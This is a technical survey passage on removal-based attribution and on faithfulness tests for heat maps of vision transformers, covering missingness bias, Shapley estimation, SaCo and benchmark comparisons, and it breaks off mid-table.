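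On five datasets, including flowers, dogs and indoor scenes, FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation of the six methods tested. Faithfulness correlation measures how well a map's values predict the change in output when random groups of pixels are removed. Its correlations ranged from only 0.034 to 0.156, and on the flower images its 0.035 was barely above the 0.032 of Chefer and colleagues' method. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the output changes. FocusViT also selects its layers by a faithfulness score, so a narrow lead on a related test is weak evidence that its maps are much more faithful.

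## Token ablation and what it means to remove a patch

Token ablation tests a patch's effect directly by removing it, while gradient and relevance methods estimate its contribution from the intact image. A network trained on complete images has no obvious way to process an incomplete one, so we have to decide what "removed" means.

Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which output to explain, and how to summarise the effects as a number for each feature. With images, the first choice needs the most care, because the way a feature is removed can change the output more than the loss of its content does.

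### Six ways to remove a patch

| Removal | What we do | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or mean colour | Paint the patch in one colour | A flat square with sharp borders |
| Blur | Replace the patch with a blurred copy | Broad shapes and colours |
| In-painting | Let a generative model fill the gap | Realistic content, perhaps the same as before |
| Mask token | Replace the token with a fixed vector | A token that still takes part in attention |
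| Blocked attention | Give the token zero attention weight in every layer | The position of the gap, and larger weights on other tokens |
| Token dropping | Leave the token out of the computation | The same as blocked attention |

A model can process a black square as image content, since real objects can be black. Painting a patch black can also leave the image unchanged, for example at the border of a brain scan, which is often black already.

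Blurring a patch keeps a lot of its information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what the photographs showed. Blurring a patch therefore tests only whether the model needs the patch's fine detail.

In-painting avoids strange-looking images but may put back what we removed. If we remove a cow's ear, a good generative model may draw another one, because the rest of the cow makes an ear likely. The "cow" score would then barely change, even if the ear mattered a lot to the original prediction.

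Blocked attention sets every attention score that points to the removed token to negative infinity before the softmax. The exponential of that score is zero, so the token gets no weight. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) shows that if every layer does this, the class token ends up exactly as if we had dropped the patch. Blocking makes it convenient to process many images together, because they all keep the same number of tokens. If the classifier uses the average of the tokens, we also have to leave the blocked tokens out of that average.

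Setting a patch's attention weight to zero after the softmax gives a different result from dropping its token. In the earlier example with a patch of sky and a cow's ear, dropping the sky's token raised the output of the attention step from 1.8 points to 6. If we instead zero the sky's weight after the softmax, the ear keeps its original weight and the output stays at 1.8.

So token dropping isn't completely neutral. The rise from 1.8 to 6 could be a real effect of the sky or a side effect of removing it, and we can't determine which from the change in the score. The remaining tokens also keep their position codes, so the model still has information about the shape and location of the gap.

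Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measured how close several removal methods come to the true absence of an image. They removed every image token from 100 samples in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and compared its answers with those it gave to the question alone. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

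| Replacement for the image | KL divergence from text-only answers |
| --- | --- |
| Blocked attention | 0.37 |
| Average image token | 1.38 |
| Padding token used as a mask | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

Blocked attention came closest by a wide margin. This test has no equivalent for an ordinary ViT, which can't classify anything without an image. The choice of method also mattered less for the final result, a score for how much the model relied on text. The other five methods ranked the samples in nearly the same order as blocked attention, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99.

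### From removals to a heat map

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one patch at a time and gives it the resulting drop in the score as its value.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many patches at once. Jain and colleagues' version makes 1,000 copies of an image with random patches missing, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the scores:

score ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the patches present

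The fitted weights form the heat map. The fit also penalises large weights, which makes it more stable.

RISE also uses random copies but does not fit a formula to their scores. In its simplest form, it computes a patch's value as the average score over all the copies that contain the patch.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the N patches are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the patches in the set S are present. The Shapley value of patch i is a weighted sum over all sets that don't contain it:

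φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of patches in S. This is the same as adding the patches in a random order, noting how much the output rises when patch i arrives, and averaging over all orders.

Shapley values add up to the output for the complete image minus the output with no patches. Patches with identical effects get equal values, and a patch that never changes the output gets 0. Shapley values are the only ones that meet these conditions and also ensure that a patch's value for the sum of two outputs equals the sum of its values for each output.

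An exact calculation for 196 patches needs the output for 2¹⁹⁶ sets, or about 10⁵⁹ runs. KernelSHAP approximates it with a linear fit much like LIME's, but it forces the patch values to add up to the right total and weights each set by

(N − 1) / [C(N, |S|) × |S| × (N − |S|)]

where C(N, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With all sets included, this fit gives the exact Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large sets, where a single patch's effect is easiest to see. With 196 patches, KernelSHAP draws a set of one patch about 49 times as often as a set of 98.

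### When either of two patches is enough

If the output is 1 when at least one of the cow's two ears is visible and 0 otherwise, occlusion gives each ear a score of 0, as before. To compute the Shapley values, we add the ears in a random order. The first ear raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each ear comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Suppose instead that the model needs both ears. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each ear a value of 1. The Shapley values are still 1/2, because the ear added last now gets all the credit. The table compares all four methods. For LIME, it weights the four combinations of ears equally and applies no penalty. For RISE, each ear is present half the time, and the number in brackets is the value of a patch of sky that never affects the output.

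| Method | Either ear is enough | Both ears are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0 each | 1 each |
| LIME | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| RISE | 1 each (sky 3/4) | 1/2 each (sky 1/4) |
| Shapley values | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Shapley values avoid the misleading zeros, but unlike occlusion, they can't distinguish interchangeable evidence from evidence that works only in combination. Occlusion is better for predicting what happens if something covers one ear, while Shapley values are better for finding where the evidence is. RISE gives different scores for the two kinds of evidence, but each ear scores 1/4 higher than the sky in both cases, so a rescaled map would look the same.

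LIME and Shapley values agree here only because there are two patches. With three patches, any one of which is enough, LIME gives each patch a score of 1/4, while each patch's Shapley value is 1/3.

### Missingness bias in a convolutional network

All four methods need the model's output on incomplete images, and Jain and colleagues showed that this output can be badly misleading. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropping the tokens for ViT-S, a ViT of similar size.

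ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were painted black. ViT-S classified the same altered photographs as a flatworm or a sea slug.

The same drift appeared across the dataset. When Jain and colleagues blackened a random half of every image, ResNet-50's predictions moved towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble a pattern of black squares. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when they removed the least salient patches first, so the loss of important content can't explain the drift.

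Filling the patches with the mean colour, random colours or random pixels gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not eliminate it.

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on both models. For ResNet-50, they tried eight fill colours, including black, white and red, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed little better than random maps would. The ViT-S maps agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token requires no fill colour, so their agreement doesn't show that they were correct.

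Their top-k test, which removes the k highest-ranked patches and checks whether the predicted class changes, is more informative. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings for each model: its own LIME map, a map from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, a map from the other architecture, and a random map. For ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the model's own map from a random one. For ViT-S, the model's own map changed the most predictions, followed by the map from the other seed. The ResNet-50 map and the random map changed few predictions.

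The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so it can't show which one reduces the bias. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested ViT-S with black patches. It showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead of blacking out the patches reduced the bias further, so both factors contributed.

A model can also learn to treat a black square as missing. Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blackened. It was much more stable, and the top-k test now distinguished its LIME map from a random one.

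### A ViT that misses a visible tumour

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on brain scans. The model correctly detected a tumour in one complete scan. When they blackened irrelevant patches, it predicted "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Blackening patches biased its predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when they avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely.

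Using a ViT isn't enough to prevent missingness bias. How we remove patches also matters, because black patches can mislead both ViTs and convolutional networks. On ImageNet, by contrast, ViT-B/16's accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points when Shi and colleagues masked mostly background patches. A model's tolerance for missing patches seems to depend on what it has learned as well as on its design.

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and ablated images:

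bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of ablated images. This is a KL divergence. If the model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the ablated ones, the bias is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. Because it uses only totals, ten scans that change from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten that change the other way cancel out.

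Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its class scores z with an affine formula:

corrected scores = Wz + b

For m classes, W is an m by m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. Sridhar and colleagues fit both on pairs of complete and ablated images, to make the corrected prediction for the ablated image match the model's prediction for the complete one. With four classes, there are 20 numbers to learn, and the fits took at most five seconds. The training objective is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of missing patches, because the bias changes with that fraction.

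The table gives their bias measure for three medical datasets, averaged over fractions from 0 to 15/16. Lower is better.

| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean colour | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Blocked attention | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining on ablated images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
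| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

MCal has less bias than retraining on two of the three datasets and requires far less computation. But MCal has the advantage of a separate correction for each fraction, while the retrained model must handle them all. With a single correction for all fractions, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

Blocking attention should be equivalent to dropping tokens, but it reduced missingness bias only slightly on two datasets and increased it on the brain scans. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, which discards tokens to find misleading cues, repeats the claim that this causes no missingness bias. The blocked-attention results suggest that the claim is too strong.

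However, the measure itself may explain part of the result. It counts a shift to "healthy" as bias even when the missing patches include the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer. MCal learns to restore the original answer whether or not the tumour remains visible, so a low value shows that the class frequencies are back to normal, not that the model is using the remaining patches correctly. The scan with the visible tumour is better evidence of bias than the averages.

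MCal is also limited in how it can change a heat map. Suppose LIME explains a class score and we use the same correction for every fraction. Adding b changes only the constant in LIME's formula, not the patch weights. Multiplying by W replaces the "tumour" map with a weighted mixture of the original maps for all classes. This could help if the uncorrected scores mix up the classes, but it can't give weight to a patch that had none in any of the original maps.

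Sridhar and colleagues found that after correction with MCal, the model kept more of its confidence when only the patches ranked highest by LIME and SHAP remained. It also lost less confidence when they removed those patches. Both results could mean that the corrected model is less sensitive to missing patches, so they are weak evidence that MCal improves the rankings.

MCal is still useful to someone who can access a model's class scores but can't retrain it or block its attention. With many classes, W becomes large and may overfit, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large values or using only the diagonal of W.

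### How much of an image can a ViT lose?

Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S behaved almost the same with and without training on incomplete images, and concluded that such training is unnecessary if we drop tokens. Covert and colleagues disagree, having tested removing patches by blocking attention to them, setting their attention weights to zero after the softmax, blacking them out, zeroing their tokens, and replacing them with random patches from other images. Without extra training, most of these methods worked well until about a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, the predictions moved further from those for the complete image as more patches were removed.

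Once the model was fine-tuned on incomplete images, blocking attention and zeroing patches worked about equally well, and both worked better than any method without fine-tuning. A zeroed patch always produces the same vector before the model adds its position code, so it acts as a mask token. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding with the retrained ResNet-50 that a placeholder does little harm once the model has learned that it marks missing content.

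It isn't clear why the two studies' results differ. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned ViTs on smaller datasets, such as a ten-class subset of ImageNet and X-rays of bones, and Sridhar and colleagues also fine-tuned theirs on medical images. That kind of fine-tuning may make a model less able to handle missing patches. I would test any new model by removing random patches before relying on token dropping.

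The problem is especially serious for Shapley values. Their formula gives every set size equal total weight, so half of each value comes from images missing more than half of their patches. Occlusion largely avoids this because it removes only one patch at a time.

### Training a second model to estimate Shapley values

Covert and colleagues' method, ViT Shapley, combines fine-tuning with a second ViT that predicts the Shapley values directly:

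1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random patches missing. Its target is the original model's prediction for the complete image.
2. Train a second ViT, the explainer, to output one value per patch for each class. For a random set of patches, the sum of their values should match the change in the class probability when only those patches are present.
3. Add the same small amount to every patch's value, so that they add up to the difference between the probability for the complete image and the probability with no patches.

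The training never uses true Shapley values, which would take too long to compute. Covert and colleagues prove that the explainer's average error is at most

√(2H × (L − L*))

where L is the explainer's training loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.9. Reducing the loss towards L* therefore forces the error towards zero. We don't normally know L*, though, so the formula doesn't tell us how large the error is for a particular explainer.

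Training the explainer on two GPUs took about 19 hours for the ten-class dataset and 60 hours for the X-rays. After that, explaining an image takes a single run, whereas Covert and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP would need about 120,000 runs per image to reach the same accuracy. Training an explainer therefore makes sense only when there are many images to explain for the same classifier.

On the ten-class dataset, ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.691 (lower is better), compared with 0.860 for RISE, 0.917 for occlusion and 0.951 for a random order. We would expect occlusion to score poorly if many patches can substitute for one another. The comparison somewhat favours ViT Shapley, because the test uses the same fine-tuned classifier that its explainer was trained to explain.

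Su and Luo left ViT Shapley out of their own comparison because it "achieves only 0.294" on this dataset, measured as the difference between two areas. The insertion and deletion scores that Covert and colleagues published differ by exactly that amount (0.985 − 0.691), so the number probably comes from their table, where it is the largest difference of any method. Their fine-tuned classifier's confidence stays high when many patches are missing, which makes all the differences small. Comparing 0.294 with results from another classifier is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the method.

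A more serious concern is that fine-tuning changes the meaning of removal. The ideal fine-tuned classifier outputs what the original model would predict on average, given the patches that remain. Suppose the original model outputs 1 if it detects a cow and 0 otherwise, and ignores the pasture entirely. Suppose also that 10% of all photographs contain cows, but 90% of those with a pasture do. The ideal fine-tuned classifier then gives these probabilities for a photograph of a cow on a pasture:

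| Visible patches | Probability of "cow" |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| Pasture only | 0.9 |
| Cow only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value of the pasture is the average of 0.9 − 0.1 and 1 − 1, which is 0.4. The cow gets 0.5, so the pasture receives almost as much credit even though the original model doesn't use it. These values fairly describe how informative the visible patches are about the model's prediction, but they would mislead someone checking whether the model relies on grass.

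Dropping tokens from the original model tests that model directly, but its outputs may be unreliable when many patches are missing. Jain and colleagues object to retraining in general because an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original. I think it is better to study the original model when we want to know which patches it uses, as long as we remove few enough for its outputs to stay sensible.

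### The limits of token dropping

A token represents a whole patch, so we can't drop part of one. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that overlapped the area they wanted to remove, which removed more of the image than intended. A square of 14 by 14 pixels can overlap four patches, and dropping all four removes 1,024 pixels instead of 196. Methods that gradually fade a patch to find the smallest important area can't use token dropping, because a token is either present or absent.

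Token dropping is also awkward in windowed models such as Swin. Blocking attention can hide a token within its window, but Swin later merges groups of four neighbouring tokens, and the missing token leaves an empty slot in its group. We have to fill that slot, which brings back the problem of choosing a neutral placeholder. If we remove all 49 tokens in a window, the attention step there also has no tokens to attend to. Jain et al. and Covert et al. tested token removal on plain ViTs, so their results don't show how well it would work in Swin.

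Even in a plain ViT, dropping a token removes every kind of content at that location. The result, like any heat map, can't separate the effect of a pasture's green color from that of its fine blades of grass. Blurring can help because it removes the blades but leaves the green. Removing selected Fourier components separates this kind of content more precisely.

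## Testing whether a heat map is faithful

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a trained ViT, so researchers test maps indirectly. Some remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and record how the output changes. Others scramble the model or disturb the image and record how the map changes. Still others compare the map with an object that a person has outlined. Which method scores best often depends on the test.

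### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularized two tests, deletion and insertion, along with the RISE method. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an image without usable detail and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

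For the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues paint removed pixels in a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For the insertion test, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region added to a plain canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier.

Deletion and insertion can disagree even when they fill hidden patches the same way. Suppose an image has four patches, showing two ears, grass and sky. The model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 if the visible ears are enough for it to recognize the cow, and 0.1 if not. Map A ranks both ears first, while Map B ranks one ear first and the other last.

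| Area under the curve | Either ear is enough | Both ears are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, map A (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Insertion, map A (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If either ear is enough for the prediction, inserting the first ear raises the probability all the way, so insertion can't distinguish the maps. If both ears are necessary, deleting the first one lowers the probability all the way, so deletion can't distinguish them.

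*EvalAttAI* (2023) cites evidence of methods doing well on deletion but poorly on insertion, and vice versa. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that insertion favours spread-out maps, which add secondary evidence to an empty image early on, while deletion favours sharp ones. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image.

*Look at the Variance!* (2021) prefers deletion for the same reason. In its insertion tests on the convolutional network ResNet50V2, RISE scored 0.546, but occlusion, which measures the effect of covering each region, scored only 0.154, below the 0.233 of a random map. This is probably not because the random map explains the model better, but because the regions whose removal hurts the model most are often not enough for it to recognise the object.

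### Judging removal by removal

RISE computes its heat map from the model's scores on images with random parts hidden. The deletion test then evaluates the map by hiding parts of the image. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values also rely on hiding parts of the input, so for all four methods, a good deletion score partly reflects the similarity between the method and the test.

The map and the test can also share an error. If black patches push a brain-scan classifier towards "healthy" (the missingness bias described earlier), a map made with black patches will include that effect, and a deletion test with black patches will confirm it. Using a different fill for the test is an easy check, although two fills can bias a model in the same way.

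In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion score. At each training step, they keep only the k highest-ranked features, with k chosen at random, and compare the model's output with its output for the full image. Because every k is equally likely, making the two outputs match more closely on average also improves the area under the insertion curve.

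Møller and colleagues state that they assume this kind of faithfulness is desirable. They also show that the ranking with the best area gives the best set of every size only if the best sets are nested, so that the best pair of patches contains the best single patch, and so on for larger sets. This condition can easily fail. For example, a cow's muzzle might be the best single patch while its two ears are the best pair, and then no ranking can be best at both sizes. They report that their maps also do well on tests of stability and weight randomization, which is more informative than a high score on the quantity they optimised.

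*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) uses insertion and deletion scores to train the classifier itself. The scores can then improve because the model has changed, even if the explanation method is no better.

This circularity does little harm if we want to predict what happens when something covers part of the image, but it matters when we use the score as evidence of how the model processed the intact image.

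### Faithfulness correlation and SaCo

Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels instead of following the map's ranking. For each group, we add up the map's values for those pixels and record how much the output drops when they are removed. The score is the correlation between the sums and the drops. It tests the map's values as well as their order, but it assumes that the effects of pixels add up. The groups must also be large enough to change the output measurably, and larger groups make the image less natural.

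Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object to cumulative removal because it tests the lowest-ranked pixels only after everything else has gone. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), removes one group at a time:

1. Rank the pixels by their value on the map and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually 10.
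2. Replace each group separately with the image's mean value and record the drop in the probability of the predicted class.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the larger total on the map causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between the two totals. Otherwise, subtract it.
4. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose three groups have map totals of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group causes a larger drop than the other two, as it should, which adds the differences in map totals, 3 and 5. The second should cause a larger drop than the third but doesn't, which subtracts 2. The score is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

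A random map scores about zero on average, which is an advantage over the older tests, where random maps sometimes beat established methods. Integrated gradients did best of all methods on three tests that remove the most important pixels first, and worst on one that removes the least important pixels first.

The table gives SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over three ViTs. ATTCAT is another method based on attention.

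| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

With K = 5 groups, ATTCAT does slightly worse than rollout, but with K = 20 it does much better than Chefer and colleagues' method, so the choice of K can change the ranking. Using gradients makes a larger difference. With K = 10, weighting last-layer attention by its gradient raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, and also aggregating across layers raised it to 0.456.

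SaCo still depends on how the model reacts to patches of mean colour. It also ignores how much larger one drop is than another, so drops of 0.101 and 0.9 count the same when compared with a drop of 0.100. Like occlusion, it misses redundant evidence when the interchangeable parts fall into different groups. Ties count in the map's favour, so if no single group made any difference, every map would score 1.

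SaCo correlates with the older tests at 0.18 to 0.22, whereas those tests correlate with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures something the others miss. That may be right, but a noisy test would also correlate poorly with the rest.

### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the classifier down to the first layer, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained model. A method that gives similar maps in either comparison can't reveal what the model learned.

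Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed a test that randomizes the network's weights and checks whether the heat map changes. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero, but it stayed high if they took absolute values first. They could also still make out the bird from the photograph in the new maps. Both methods multiply by the image, so its outline can remain visible whatever the weights are. Displaying absolute values therefore hides the signs, which are the part of the map that depends most on the model.

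Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map could depend on the weights in an arbitrary way and still pass. The outcome also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the randomization test on convolutional networks and simple multilayer perceptrons. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a transformer designed to be explained patch by patch, and the maps changed a great deal. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied it to maps of wavelet coefficients. The first stage of the test, randomizing the classifier, is uninformative for rollout because it can't change a map that doesn't use the class score.

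### Retraining without the important pixels

Remove-and-retrain tests heat maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, training a new model on the damaged images and measuring its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on damaged images, they are not unfamiliar to it when it is tested. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the maps found useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues introduced the test and found that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026).

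A correct map can fail the remove-and-retrain test because the new model need not use the same evidence as the old one. If the original classifier recognises cows only by their ears and the map marks the ears, a new classifier trained on images without the ears can learn to use hooves. The new classifier can also learn to recognise a cow from the shape of the removed area. Remove-and-retrain is therefore better at showing which pixels are informative than which ones a particular model used. It also requires training a new model for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

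### Stability and maps under attack

Max-Sensitivity adds small random changes to an image and records the largest change in the map. Lower scores are better, but a method that always puts a bright spot in the centre would score zero. If a small change to the image alters how the model classifies it, a faithful map should change as well.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless made stability the basis of what they call a faithful ViT. Their method adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a generative network trained for this task) and gives the cleaned image to the ViT. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to replicate the results. They changed each image's pixels by up to 8/255 of their range to mislead the classifier, then measured how much the map overlapped with the object's outline. DeiT is a ViT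 trained with less data, and attribution rollout is a newer method related to that of Chefer and colleagues.

| Overlap under attack | ViT | ViT with denoising | DeiT | DeiT with denoising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer attention | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
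| Attribution rollout | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Denoising helped every method on the ViT, though it helped LRP only slightly. On DeiT, it helped only three of the six. Kurek and colleagues suggest that it helps most with methods that use gradients. They confirmed the general trend but mostly got lower scores than Hu and colleagues, who had reported an overlap of 0.62 without denoising and 0.65 with it for Chefer and colleagues' method. Kurek and colleagues had to rely on outdated, incomplete code, which may explain part of the gap. Denoising also increased running time more than tenfold in some cases, so they reject the claim that it is efficient.

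Kurek and colleagues could not verify two of the original theorems as stated. They found a counterexample to one and proved revised versions of both. The definition behind the theorems requires only that the top-ranked patches and the prediction stay nearly the same for similar images. They would rather call such a model robust than faithful, and "robust" is the better name. The experiments in the table measure localization, and the maps explain a ViT applied to a cleaned-up image, not the original ViT on the original image.

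### Pointing at the object

The pointing game and its energy version also test localization, so neither gives credit for evidence outside the object. The pointing game checks only the map's brightest pixel. The energy version uses the whole map and computes the share of its total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline, so large central boxes no longer inflate the score. A uniform map scores the fraction of the image that the object covers.

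### Thirteen methods on eight models

In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 explanation methods, including most of those described so far, to eight models. They used 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The models were ResNet-50 and seven transformers: ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT.

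The table shows pointing-game results for five of the models. A random point scores about 0.61.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
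| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – |

Grad-CAM scores 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than a random point. EfficientViT's linear attention appears to spread information almost evenly over the final grid. On 20 images, the strength of its final features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin. Grad-CAM still produces a sharp peak on EfficientViT, but often in the wrong place.

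Across all pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orderings of the methods was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. A method's success on a convolutional network is therefore a weak reason to choose it for a transformer.

The energy scores, which Nishankar and colleagues computed for six gradient and CAM methods, are much lower. No method exceeded 0.60 on any model, while a uniform map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

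Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.090, followed by RISE at 0.186. But rollout's maps were nearly flat, and its pointing-game score of 0.64 was barely above chance. Grad-CAM++ was the least stable, with an average Max-Sensitivity of 17.18. A few images caused most of that high average. In a separate run with 100 images, the median was about 2 and the maximum was 523.

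Faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods (p = 0.57). Each test removed 224 random pixels, about 0.4% of the image, and repeated this 20 times. A correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically varies by about 1/√19, or 0.23, from sample to sample. The scores for individual images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, about as much as we would expect from chance.

Taking absolute values may be part of the problem, because a pixel that counts against "cow" is then wrongly expected to lower the "cow" score when removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM's maps have no negative values and its scores were also near zero. AttnLRP scored −0.009, although it had scored best in Achtibat and colleagues' own removal test on the same architecture. The benchmark is better evidence against this way of running the test than against the methods.

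Nishankar and colleagues add several caveats. They used a single random seed and mostly default settings, and they cut removals per image from the default of 100 to 20 to save time. The models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. With eight models, the statistical tests can detect only large differences. Scores can also depend on the software implementation. Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main results and 0.27 with a different implementation.

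The scores may also come from fewer images than the 1,000 that Nishankar and colleagues say they used for every score. Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce the chance error in faithfulness correlation to about 0.007, but the published averages are typically about 0.03 from zero, as we would expect from 50 to 60 images. All 22 pointing-game scores for MobileViT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, which also fits 50 images. The pattern may have another cause, but small differences in these tables are weak evidence. Grad-CAM's collapse on EfficientViT is large enough to be credible even if only about 50 images were used.

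### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the way patches are removed affects deletion results. Their model used DINOv3 to process the slices of a breast MRI scan and classified the scan as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tried four ways of removing patches. The black and white fills were ten standard deviations below and above the mean intensity, well outside the range of the test scans. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Grad-SAM and HiResCAM are two other methods that use class gradients.

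| Method | Black | White | Scan's lowest intensity | Blocked attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
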